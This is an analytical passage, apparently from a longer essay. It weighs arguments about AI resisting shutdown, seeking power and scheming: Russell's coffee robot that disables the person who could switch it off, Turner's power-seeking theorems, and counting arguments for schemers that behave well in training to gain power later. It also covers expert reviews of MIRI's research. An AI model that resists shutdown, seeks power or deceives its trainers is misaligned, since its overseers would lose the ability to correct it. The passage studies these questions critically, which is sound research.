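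They will have to act on some forecast anyway. Carlsmith remarks that our decisions about the future are often bets on it, even if nobody has written down the odds. A company that goes on building more capable systems is betting that releasing them, finding their faults and repairing them will keep working on machines more powerful than any it has worked on so far. The history of cars, planes and electricity supports Barnett and his co-authors, as does the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but their prediction is also untested for a machine able to resist correction.

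## Two theoretical arguments put to the test

People who expect a powerful machine to resist correction usually rely on instrumental convergence, which Omohundro illustrated with his chess robot, or on the counting argument. The counting argument holds that bad goals vastly outnumber good ones among the goals a machine could have, so training will probably produce a bad one. Theorists have stated both arguments precisely enough for a skeptic to identify the step where each moves from a claim about mathematics to a claim about machines.

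### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive any more than horns do. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, disagreed in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

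Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 10% chance that the person will switch the robot off, a robot that ignores the button has an expected reward of 0.9, and one that presses it gets 1. The best policy is to press the button, even if the chance is one in a million. Russell had given the robot no hatred and no survival instinct, so he called his point a simple mathematical observation.

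LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. He said people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give it an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes. In the example, if the robot loses 5 points for harming somebody, pressing the button is worth −4, so the robot leaves the person alone.

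Zador doubted that killing people would be the best solution even without a penalty, since people might retaliate. He added that an omnipotent robot could just as well put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that he was also trying to avoid a robot nobody could switch off. Zador's suggestion shows why a single safeguard may not be enough. The forcefield harms nobody, so the robot with the penalty gets 1 by building it and only 0.9 by leaving its switch exposed. The designer can add a second penalty for forcefields, but then has to anticipate what the robot would try next.

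LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to survive. This is true of a task that ends, but another participant had already given the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that never ends. LeCun also said that a machine built solely to stop a rogue AI would win every time if it had similar computing power. The only support he offered was the claim that specialised machines always beat general ones. His best reply was that designers could keep a way to change the objective after seeing what went wrong, as societies do with laws.

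As an example, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this supported his own argument, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. They agreed about what Facebook had done, but the example doesn't show whether people could also correct a machine that had a reason to stop them. The moderator, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, worried that more powerful systems would make mistakes more harmful and leave less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

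LeCun's objection about existing systems bears most directly on whether anyone could test the argument. He said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without using that objective. Machines that invented new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, but nobody had a good design for one that could do so in the real world. Until someone did, he thought, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. His description of what AI could do is now out of date, since companies sell agents that plan and act over many steps. His point that a finished system does not use its training objective is still important, and it is a problem for the mathematics that followed.

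Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wrote in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides should instead have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell had shown that one reward makes one robot dangerous, and LeCun had replied that nobody would choose that reward. Neither had tried to work out what happens across all the rewards a designer might choose.

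### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to do that in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use the same kind of model as Russell, a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and chooses an action in each. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and colleagues hold the world fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

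A small case shows how this works. An agent has two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go to any of three end states and stay there. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so whatever it collects on the way does not matter. Suppose that the rewards of the four end states are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state then has the same chance of getting the highest reward, and shutdown is only one of the four:

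$$P(\text{avoiding shutdown is optimal}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

With $n$ end states beyond the junction, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is $n/(n+1)$, or about 99.9% when $n$ is 1,000. This probability does not depend on what the states contain. The agent avoids shutdown in most cases because shutting down would prevent it from reaching any of the other end states.

The theorem itself does not require random draws. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of these, shutdown gets the 10, and in the other 18, the 10 goes to a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that when relabelling some states turns one set of outcomes into part of a larger set, at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is what "most reward functions"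 means in their paper. The result holds for any initial reward function, even one that strongly favours shutdown, because they count all of its rearrangements.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward an optimal agent collects starting from state $s$ with reward function $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, because it is stuck with one random number. An agent at the junction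 has a power of 3/4, because it can pick the largest of three such numbers, which is 3/4 on average. An agent that goes to the junction is therefore seeking power in this sense, even if it has no wish to control anyone.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If the ghosts catch the player, the game reaches a single final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, an optimal player avoids dying immediately. The same reasoning suggests that an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it removes options, and would tend not to stay forever on any particular spot in the middle of a room. The tendency is therefore very general, and much of the behaviour it produces is harmless or even welcome.

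This answers Russell's and LeCun's question for optimal agents and one way of counting. It also answers people who thought that anyone who expected power-seeking must be confusing machines with human beings, since the result follows from the structure of the environment. The theorem satisfies Aaronson's demand for an external check, at least for the steps from its assumptions to its conclusion, but checking the proof does not show whether trained systems meet those assumptions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. One researcher told Turner that they often pointed colleagues at DeepMind to it, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a better reference for that audience than Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives".

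### From optimal policies to trained networks

One assumption behind the word "most" is that every rearrangement of the rewards has equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some rearrangements may be likelier in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In the small case, if designers work hard to make shutdown attractive, and each of the six assignments that favour it becomes 27 times as likely as each of the other 18, shutdown is optimal 90% of the time. This nearly reverses the forecast, although the environment and the theorem are unchanged.

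Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this into the most detailed recent criticism of the theorem. In a variation he calls Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the small case had ten sheep-counting end states in addition to the three beyond the junction, an agent with independent random rewards would choose Dreamland with a probability of 10/13, or about 77%.

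Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland. They could also say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, and it is surely right. But then the rewards of the ten states are no longer independent, and the number of states no longer indicates where the agent will go. The same doubt applies to the three end states on the other side of the junction, since we can't tell whether the agent would value them separately without knowing what it values.

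Thorstad also notes that power may be useful for many goals without every agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may want far less of it than it would need to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues count an agent as powerful if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to drink green tea or to save the whales. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why this would happen.

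Thorstad's positive case for expecting good values is weaker. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he denies that he could easily have ended up with it. This is plausible for a person with an ordinary upbringing, but a defender of the theorem will reply that nobody knows whether training shapes a machine's values as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This may mostly show that the model can predict what people want to hear, as Soares said about GPT-4's moral answers.

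Trained networks also differ from the agents in the theorem, which act optimally and see their whole environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of its environment. They expected the main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli presented at NeurIPS in 2022, dropped both requirements. It replaced optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that somebody can redirect a decision-making process to different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its goal. A process that picks the best of a few random plans is far from optimal but still retargetable. If most outcomes require the agent to stay on, then most settings of the goal lead it to stay on.

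The sequel removes the least realistic assumption, but its result is still about most settings, whereas a developer trains a network with one or a few settings chosen for a purpose.

LeCun raised another difficulty, which is that a trained network no longer uses its reward. During training, the reward determines how the program adjusts the weights. An engineer who has trained a network to play chess by rewarding it for wins can then delete the code that computes the reward, and the network will play exactly as before. Training might have given it something like a desire to win, or only a large collection of good responses to chess positions. An optimal policy, by contrast, does whatever brings the most reward, including things the agent never tried in training.

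Turner came to regard this as a serious mistake in his own paper. A colleague had told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He disagreed at the time, but later wrote that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting, but only as results about agents that contain a utility function and plan with it, as Omohundro had assumed. The theorems do not establish whether a trained network is such an agent. When the sequel came out, Turner hesitated to share it because he thought it might reinforce the misunderstanding. By 2024 he was complaining that people were lobbying in Washington for policies that seemed to rest on unsound arguments about AI risk.

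### Counting networks that fail

The arguments that worried him included the counting argument, which sets aside the reward function and counts the goals that a network might have after training. It is most common in discussions of scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other aims later. Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument as follows. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help it survive to pursue that goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

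Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tested this reasoning on a question with a known answer. A network generalises if it does well on examples outside its training data, and overfits if it has merely memorised the training examples. A network that generalises has to give specific answers to new examples, while one that overfits can answer them in any way. That means there are "more" networks that overfit, and by the same reasoning, training should select one of them.

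Suppose a network has learned its training examples perfectly and is then tested on 100 yes-or-no questions. There are $2^{100}$ ways to answer, and only one of them is entirely correct. If all of them were equally likely, the network would get about 50 questions right, and its chance of getting 80 or more would be less than one in a billion, yet trained networks often do that well.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network trained on 992 problems to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 problems right and give arbitrary answers to the rest has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that score above 50% on new problems is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to add. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should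 generalise worse, since they can express more functions that fail on new problems, but wider networks usually generalise better.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues had shown this by deliberately "poisoning" networks, rewarding them during training for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained normally on the same problem scored 98.5%. Many of the poisoned networks had weights quite close to those of the normal one, which suggests that ordinary training avoids bad solutions even though they are plentiful and nearby.

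Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, instead of to its six faces, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible sequences of amino acids make one. The creationists' count may be correct, but natural selection does not pick sequences at random.

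This is strong evidence against any argument that counts functions and treats them as equally likely. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because overfitting shows up as a low score, while a schemer capable enough to recognise a test would pass it. The good scores show that training favours networks whose answers extend sensibly to similar questions, but both a scheming network and an honest one could do that.

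One commenter also objected to Belrose and Pope's statement that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. When a network generalises badly, its developers notice, guess what was missing from the training examples, add it and try again. Part of the success that Belrose and Pope credit to training therefore comes from people correcting visible failures.

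### What to count

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave the most technical reply in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He said that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument he did not hold, because they had counted functions instead of programs. In his example, a learner is given points that lie on a straight line. Only one function describes the line, but a huge number of programs compute that function, since anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other useless code. Hubinger therefore rejects the argument that the learner will memorise the points because there is only one way to learn the line and a great many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

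Suppose that a program has 100 bits of memory. Drawing the line takes 20 bits, which leaves 80 that can hold anything, so $2^{80}$ programs draw the line. Memorising the points takes 60 bits and leaves 40 for arbitrary behaviour elsewhere, so only $2^{40}$ programs do that. Programs that draw the line are about a trillion times as numerous. In general, if a behaviour needs at least $k$ bits, its share of all programs is roughly

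$$2^{-k}$$

Counting over programs therefore favours simple behaviour and correctly predicts that networks generalise. Hubinger concludes that a counting argument is sound if it weights each possibility as training would, and that the failure of a badly weighted argument is not evidence against one that meets this condition.

Several participants had not seen this version before. One, who had spent years in the field and discussed Belrose and Pope's ideas with dozens of people, said nobody had mentioned it. Another quoted an earlier talk in which Hubinger asked how many models there are in each class and compared a model with exactly its makers' goals to Christ, of whom there could be only one. Hubinger's defenders answered that people who make such arguments use the terms "bits" and "complexity", which make sense for programs but not for functions. They conceded that the talk was very hand-wavy.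 An argument that changes this much under criticism was probably never clear enough for its supporters to rely on, but the improved version still needs an answer.

Simplicity does not obviously favour honest models. A later reply to the essay points out that "helpfulness" takes more bits to describe than "whatever happens to be in this part of the memory". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 30 bits to specify the goal of being helpful. A schemer can have any goal, so it needs no bits to specify one, but it does need machinery for long-term planning and deceit. If the machinery takes 20 bits, schemers outnumber helpful models by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand to one; if it takes 40, helpful models outnumber schemers by the same factor. The reply argues that these extra bits should be left out when discussing very capable AI, which could plan and deceive anyway. But it concedes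 that deceit also takes extra computation every time the model acts, because it has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. If training favours fast programs as well as short ones, this makes schemers less likely.

Nobody has measured these quantities. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that many of his assumptions could be wrong. He was willing to count actual settings of a network's weights, but he did not think anyone understood them well enough to do it. His reply keeps the form of the argument but makes its conclusion depend on what training favours, which is partly a question for experiment. Belrose and Pope would not call the corrected version a counting argument, since its conclusion now depends on how the possibilities are weighted rather than how many there are. *Counting arguments in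 AI safety* (2026) includes the same condition in its description of the general pattern, which moves from "many more Xs than Ys" to "probably X" only if there is no strong reason to expect Ys.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler form of the argument in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI would aim at something other than what its makers trained it to aim at because there are many ways to perform well in training. One reader, who reviewed Belrose and Pope's essay after the book came out and thinks superintelligence may well kill everyone for other reasons, objected that this argument would rule out things deep learning already does. For example, language models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages, even though there were many other ways to perform well on the English examples. The reader also cited an experiment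 on goal misgeneralisation, which is when a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In that experiment, a small change to the training examples had fixed the problem.

Pope and Belrose's deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what a goal is. They describe a common picture in which an AI has a goal slot and a separate engine that achieves whatever the slot contains. If that picture were right, it might make sense to ask which of countless goals training will put in the slot. They think a network instead learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our name for a pattern in the resulting behaviour. Yudkowsky believes complicated things are nothing more than their simpler parts, so they think he should probably accept that this is true of goals too. They add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for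 its task than by joining separate parts, and that an all-purpose engine would have to store a lot of information not needed for its current goal.

Pope and Belrose compare people who worry about a hidden "true" goal to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies would do just as well by snapping at small black dots, as long as most of the dots are flies. Fodor thought that natural selection could not explain why the frog aims at one and not the other, and he rejected the theory partly for this reason. Pope and Belrose reply that there is no precise inner aim to explain, because evolution and training only need to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet.

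The weak point of this reply is the word "likely". The two frogs would behave differently in a pond full of black dots that are not flies, and people who worry about scheming are worried about situations unlike those in training. One commenter pointed out that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet South Korea now has a fertility rate of about 0.78 children per woman. Another noted that a chess program is a collection of moves in particular positions, but that we can predict its moves much more simply by assuming it is trying to win. Some systems evidently behave as if they had a goal slot, whatever is inside them. Pope and Belrose are right that nobody should assume this about a network before looking at how it behaves.

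They also suggest reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Researchers can test whether these claims about real networks still hold for larger models and for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

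On this basis, Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much lower than their argument supports. Showing that a count is no evidence for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't justify being 99.9% sure that it won't arise. They also discuss what training favours, but by their own account only briefly. Belrose later explained that by "no evidence" they meant a negligible amount.

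Carlsmith thought that before anyone had trained a large network, even a person who knew all the philosophical problems with the principle of indifference should have given overfitting a "hefty" probability. He relies on a looser version of the counting argument, in which a model seems to have many ways to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody gives a reason to dismiss it. Experiments provided such a reason for overfitting. Carlsmith welcomed Belrose and Pope's attempt to debunk the theoretical arguments and said that he would change his estimate of the overall danger if all those arguments turned out to be bogus, but he expected the best evidence about scheming to come from empirical work.

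## How expert reviewers judged theoretical safety papers

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, where Carlsmith later wrote his first report, was considering a grant to MIRI. MIRI's main work at the time was Agent Foundations, a mathematical research programme on how an idealised machine should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy could not wait for experiments to settle whether this theoretical safety research was worth funding, so it asked experts to read the papers. The surviving documents include the experts' reviews, MIRI's replies and the forecasts MIRI made before the reviewers started work.

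### Karnofsky's criticism in 2012

The two organisations had been arguing for years. GiveWell (2010), which later helped set up Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was a shame so many people laughed off AI risk, but that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was not a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained at length why he still held that view of the institute.

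His first objection was about testing. He imagined that the institute had designed a superintelligent machine with a goal it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the probability of disaster above 90% if somebody switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted a comment that cryptography experts with decades of practice still discover that a published proof of security is wrong, or that its definition of security left something out. By this standard, no panel of reviewers could certify a theory of safe AI, though reviewers might be able to tell whether the theorists were making progress.

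Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores each route and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent would carry out the best-scoring action itself. He argued that a very capable tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and that people could use it to run experiments before they built an agent. He complained that Omohundro's argument for the AI drives assumed the point in dispute by defining an AI as something that has goals and acts on them.

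He made similar complaints about the institute itself. He wrote that it had passed up chances to test its own abilities, and suggested that it seek endorsements from impressive people or produce inventions that somebody would pay for. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

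MIRI took its present name in 2013 and made technical research its main activity. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky telling Karnofsky that he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later helped judge MIRI's attempts to solve such problems, also took part in the conversation.

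In a September 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky said he had once assumed that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry about AI and weren't bothering to explain them. After getting to know machine-learning researchers better, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He had also become more hopeful about work without feedback loops, partly because he had read about many philanthropists and others who achieved remarkable things mainly by reasoning. He was one of the three people behind the grant decision, so contempt for the subject probably doesn't explain its unfavourable parts.

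### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent three finished papers, an unpublished draft and a new result that nobody had written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what extra employees would add, and to avoid older work that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have helped produce.

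The other advisers were Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, and all four advisers co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out the same year. Two advisers read each of the four written results. The foundation also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, but its breakdown by paper adds up to only seven outside reviews. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, who both reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 further hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

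The outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. The advisers judged whether the work would help reduce the risk from AI. Nine of the reviews, covering the three finished papers, appear without the reviewers' names in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

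### A program that checks its own replacement

The most successful paper was by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Suppose an operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it checks a proof that the new version will leave the file alone. But the new version will rely on proofs in the same way when it installs the version after it, so the old version needs a guarantee that whatever the new one proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, which seems to rule out such a guarantee when both versions use the same logic.

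A system can, however, show that a slightly weaker one proves only true statements. Fallenstein and Kumar built a series of such systems inside HOL, a logic for checking mathematical proofs by computer. Each assumes a different number of "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove that any exist. Any statement provable in the system that assumes $n$ of these sets is true if $n+1$ of them exist. An operating system that assumes 3 can accept a successor that assumes 2, which can accept one that assumes 1, which can accept one that assumes 0, where the chain ends. A higher starting number makes the chain longer, but still finite.

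The outside reviewer of this paper believed it was the first working demonstration of such a tower, to any chosen depth, in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin the project immediately. Fallenstein and Kumar had also written a prototype that automatically proves the required theorems. They had not yet tried it on any self-updating software, or built the proof checker inside HOL that such software would need. The reviewer warned that the method might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict.

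### Putting a price on an unproved statement

Most of the other results were about a different gap in the theory of reasoning, which is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts when there isn't time to calculate them. Nobody knows the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, and a sensible person would say there is about a 1 in 10 chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory requires that probability to be 0 or 1, because the definition of π already determines the digit. A machine that has to predict the results of long calculations, including its own, will constantly face this problem.

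Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, explained that two of the papers had each solved half of the problem. The method in "Inductive Coherence" assigns probabilities that follow logical relations, so the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" assigns probabilities that follow patterns, so after many digits of π have been observed, it gives a distant digit the same chance of being a 5 as a 3. The simple ways of getting each property were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to the fifth result, logical induction.

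Its definition uses an imaginary market. Each mathematical statement has a contract that pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and the contract's price serves as the statement's probability. Prices change from day to day as a slow program works through more proofs. The traders are also programs, which buy and sell based on the prices.

Suppose there are ten contracts, one for each possible value of a digit of π, and each costs 8 cents. A trader can buy all ten for 80 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. Or suppose the contract on 7 costs 20 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who keeps selling it will make about 10 cents each time on average, because only a tenth of the digits are 7s. Prices meet the standard of logical induction if no trader whose program runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Prices that broke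 the rules of logic, or failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient program could find, would eventually give some trader that opportunity. This single requirement therefore covers both properties that MIRI had obtained separately. But it doesn't limit how long prices can take to become sensible, and the known algorithm for producing them is far too slow for practical use.

### Doubts about quality and doubts about relevance

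Open Philanthropy judged the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall, with the theorem-prover paper a notable exception. Its advisers compared the five results combined to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would be substantially faster. The comparison is harsh for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although it doesn't cover all of MIRI's work.

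Both advisers who reviewed the theorem-prover paper thought more highly of its quality than of its relevance. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected future machines to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. The other accepted that the paper was a real step towards solving MIRI's problem but doubted that practical AI would ever have that problem. They thought engineers would probably train systems to reason well and use experiments to find out whether those systems were reliable. Even so, this adviser rated the paper level with other safety proposals, because nearly all of them depended on guesses about how people would build AI.

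An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought its theorems were correct and its writing clear but found the results uninteresting. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If it takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about four seconds when $n$ is 5 and nearly 600 years when $n$ is 6. The reviewer also suspected that someone who stopped the algorithm early could not tell how far its current answer was from the final one. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. The best existing ideal of inductive reasoning cannot be computed at all, so he regarded "doubly exponential" as progress.

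An adviser criticized the same paper on grounds that would still apply with faster computers. The adviser argued that a system that misses some pattern can be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A system could also have all the properties in the paper and still assign complete certainty to a falsehood today, provided it would correct the error after enough further computation. The adviser preferred work on real programs, such as a recent correction to Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward. Q-learning makes systems systematically too optimistic about the situations they could reach, and the correction also improved performance. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected other people to do it without MIRI's help.

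Reviewers were harshest about the paper on forecasting when the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer said that any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the central proof and wrote that nobody could verify it as it stood, though they suspected it could be repaired. They also thought that assuming unlimited computing power was nearly self-defeating in a study of what to do when computing power runs short. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published the missing steps.

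MIRI had the stronger argument on another point. The same reviewer asked why the paper had ignored the simplest standard method, which follows several forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares pointed to an example in the paper designed to defeat that method. The outcomes come in longer and longer runs. A single flip of a fair coin decides every outcome in a run, and the result stays hidden until the run is over, so the best forecast is always 50%. But one long run of heads outweighs everything before it, so the standard method puts nearly all its weight on a forecaster who always predicts heads, and its forecasts are badly wrong in the next run of tails. Reviewers can check this by hand, just as MIRI could check the gaps in its proof. Mathematics therefore did provide the kind of external check that Aaronson wanted, though neither check shows whether an AI built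 in the real world would need the theorem.

Most of the advisers did not think that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, although some thought it could help. They had a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI with a very large effect on the world) within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the language models that both sides now argue about, so this judgment matters more than it did in 2016.

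Soares agreed with part of this. He wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be built on logic and that he, too, expected no strong proofs about it. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it. If a machine's rules of thumb approximate an ideal that does not work, he argued, the rules probably won't work well either. He traced the disagreement to two other beliefs, which a closer reading of the five results could not have settled. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was much harder to make a very capable machine safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first.

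### What MIRI had predicted

Beckstead, the foundation's lead investigator on the grant, had asked MIRI beforehand how it expected the reviews to go. Soares sent back probabilities, including some for the outside reviewers, and warned that he had not thought about them very hard.

| Result | Bad | Meh | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strong praise from its one outside reviewer |
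| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent, but two unenthusiastic reviewers |
| Paper on delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews, one reporting gaps in the proof |
| Unpublished draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |

MIRI's general prediction was that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would be so whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, a cool reception is weak evidence. Soares believed that "Inductive Coherence" was progress and still gave it an 80% chance of a "bad" or "meh". Even if reviewers were certain to be unimpressed by a paper that made no progress, somebody who began at even odds should lower their confidence in the paper only to

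$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+1} \approx 44\%$$

after reading a lukewarm review.

The prediction is only a partial defence of MIRI, however. Soares had given the theorem-prover paper a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it got one. Evidently an outsider could recognise good work from MIRI, at least in a field with established standards, so it is harder to blame the other papers' cool reviews entirely on the reviewers' unfamiliarity with MIRI's aims. Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. The reviewer who found gaps in the proof did not go quite that far, but the comments raised specific problems that MIRI had to act on and that the overall grade did not show.

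Yudkowsky's comments before the review made any grade harder to interpret. He wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looks like clearer concepts. In his example, people joke that holding a machine's off switch might be dangerous, and progress begins when they realise that nobody knows how to make a machine indifferent to whether somebody uses it. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for doing so had failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as a large advance because it gave other people something definite to repair. He expected the eventual solutions to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

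He may be right, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards. But most ideas that look obvious are not good, and if he is right, saying that a student could have done the work in two days is not a criticism of it. Success then has to be judged by something other than reviewers' admiration. Soares suggested a track record. He wrote that MIRI chose its problems based on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to communicate, and that outsiders would find it easier to judge those intuitions as MIRI solved its problems or failed to.

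The first such test came quickly. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and accepted most of the criticism as reasonable, but said that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction. One reviewer had written that the methods in the paper on delays would not lead to significant future work. If logical induction was as good as MIRI thought, that prediction was wrong.

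### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

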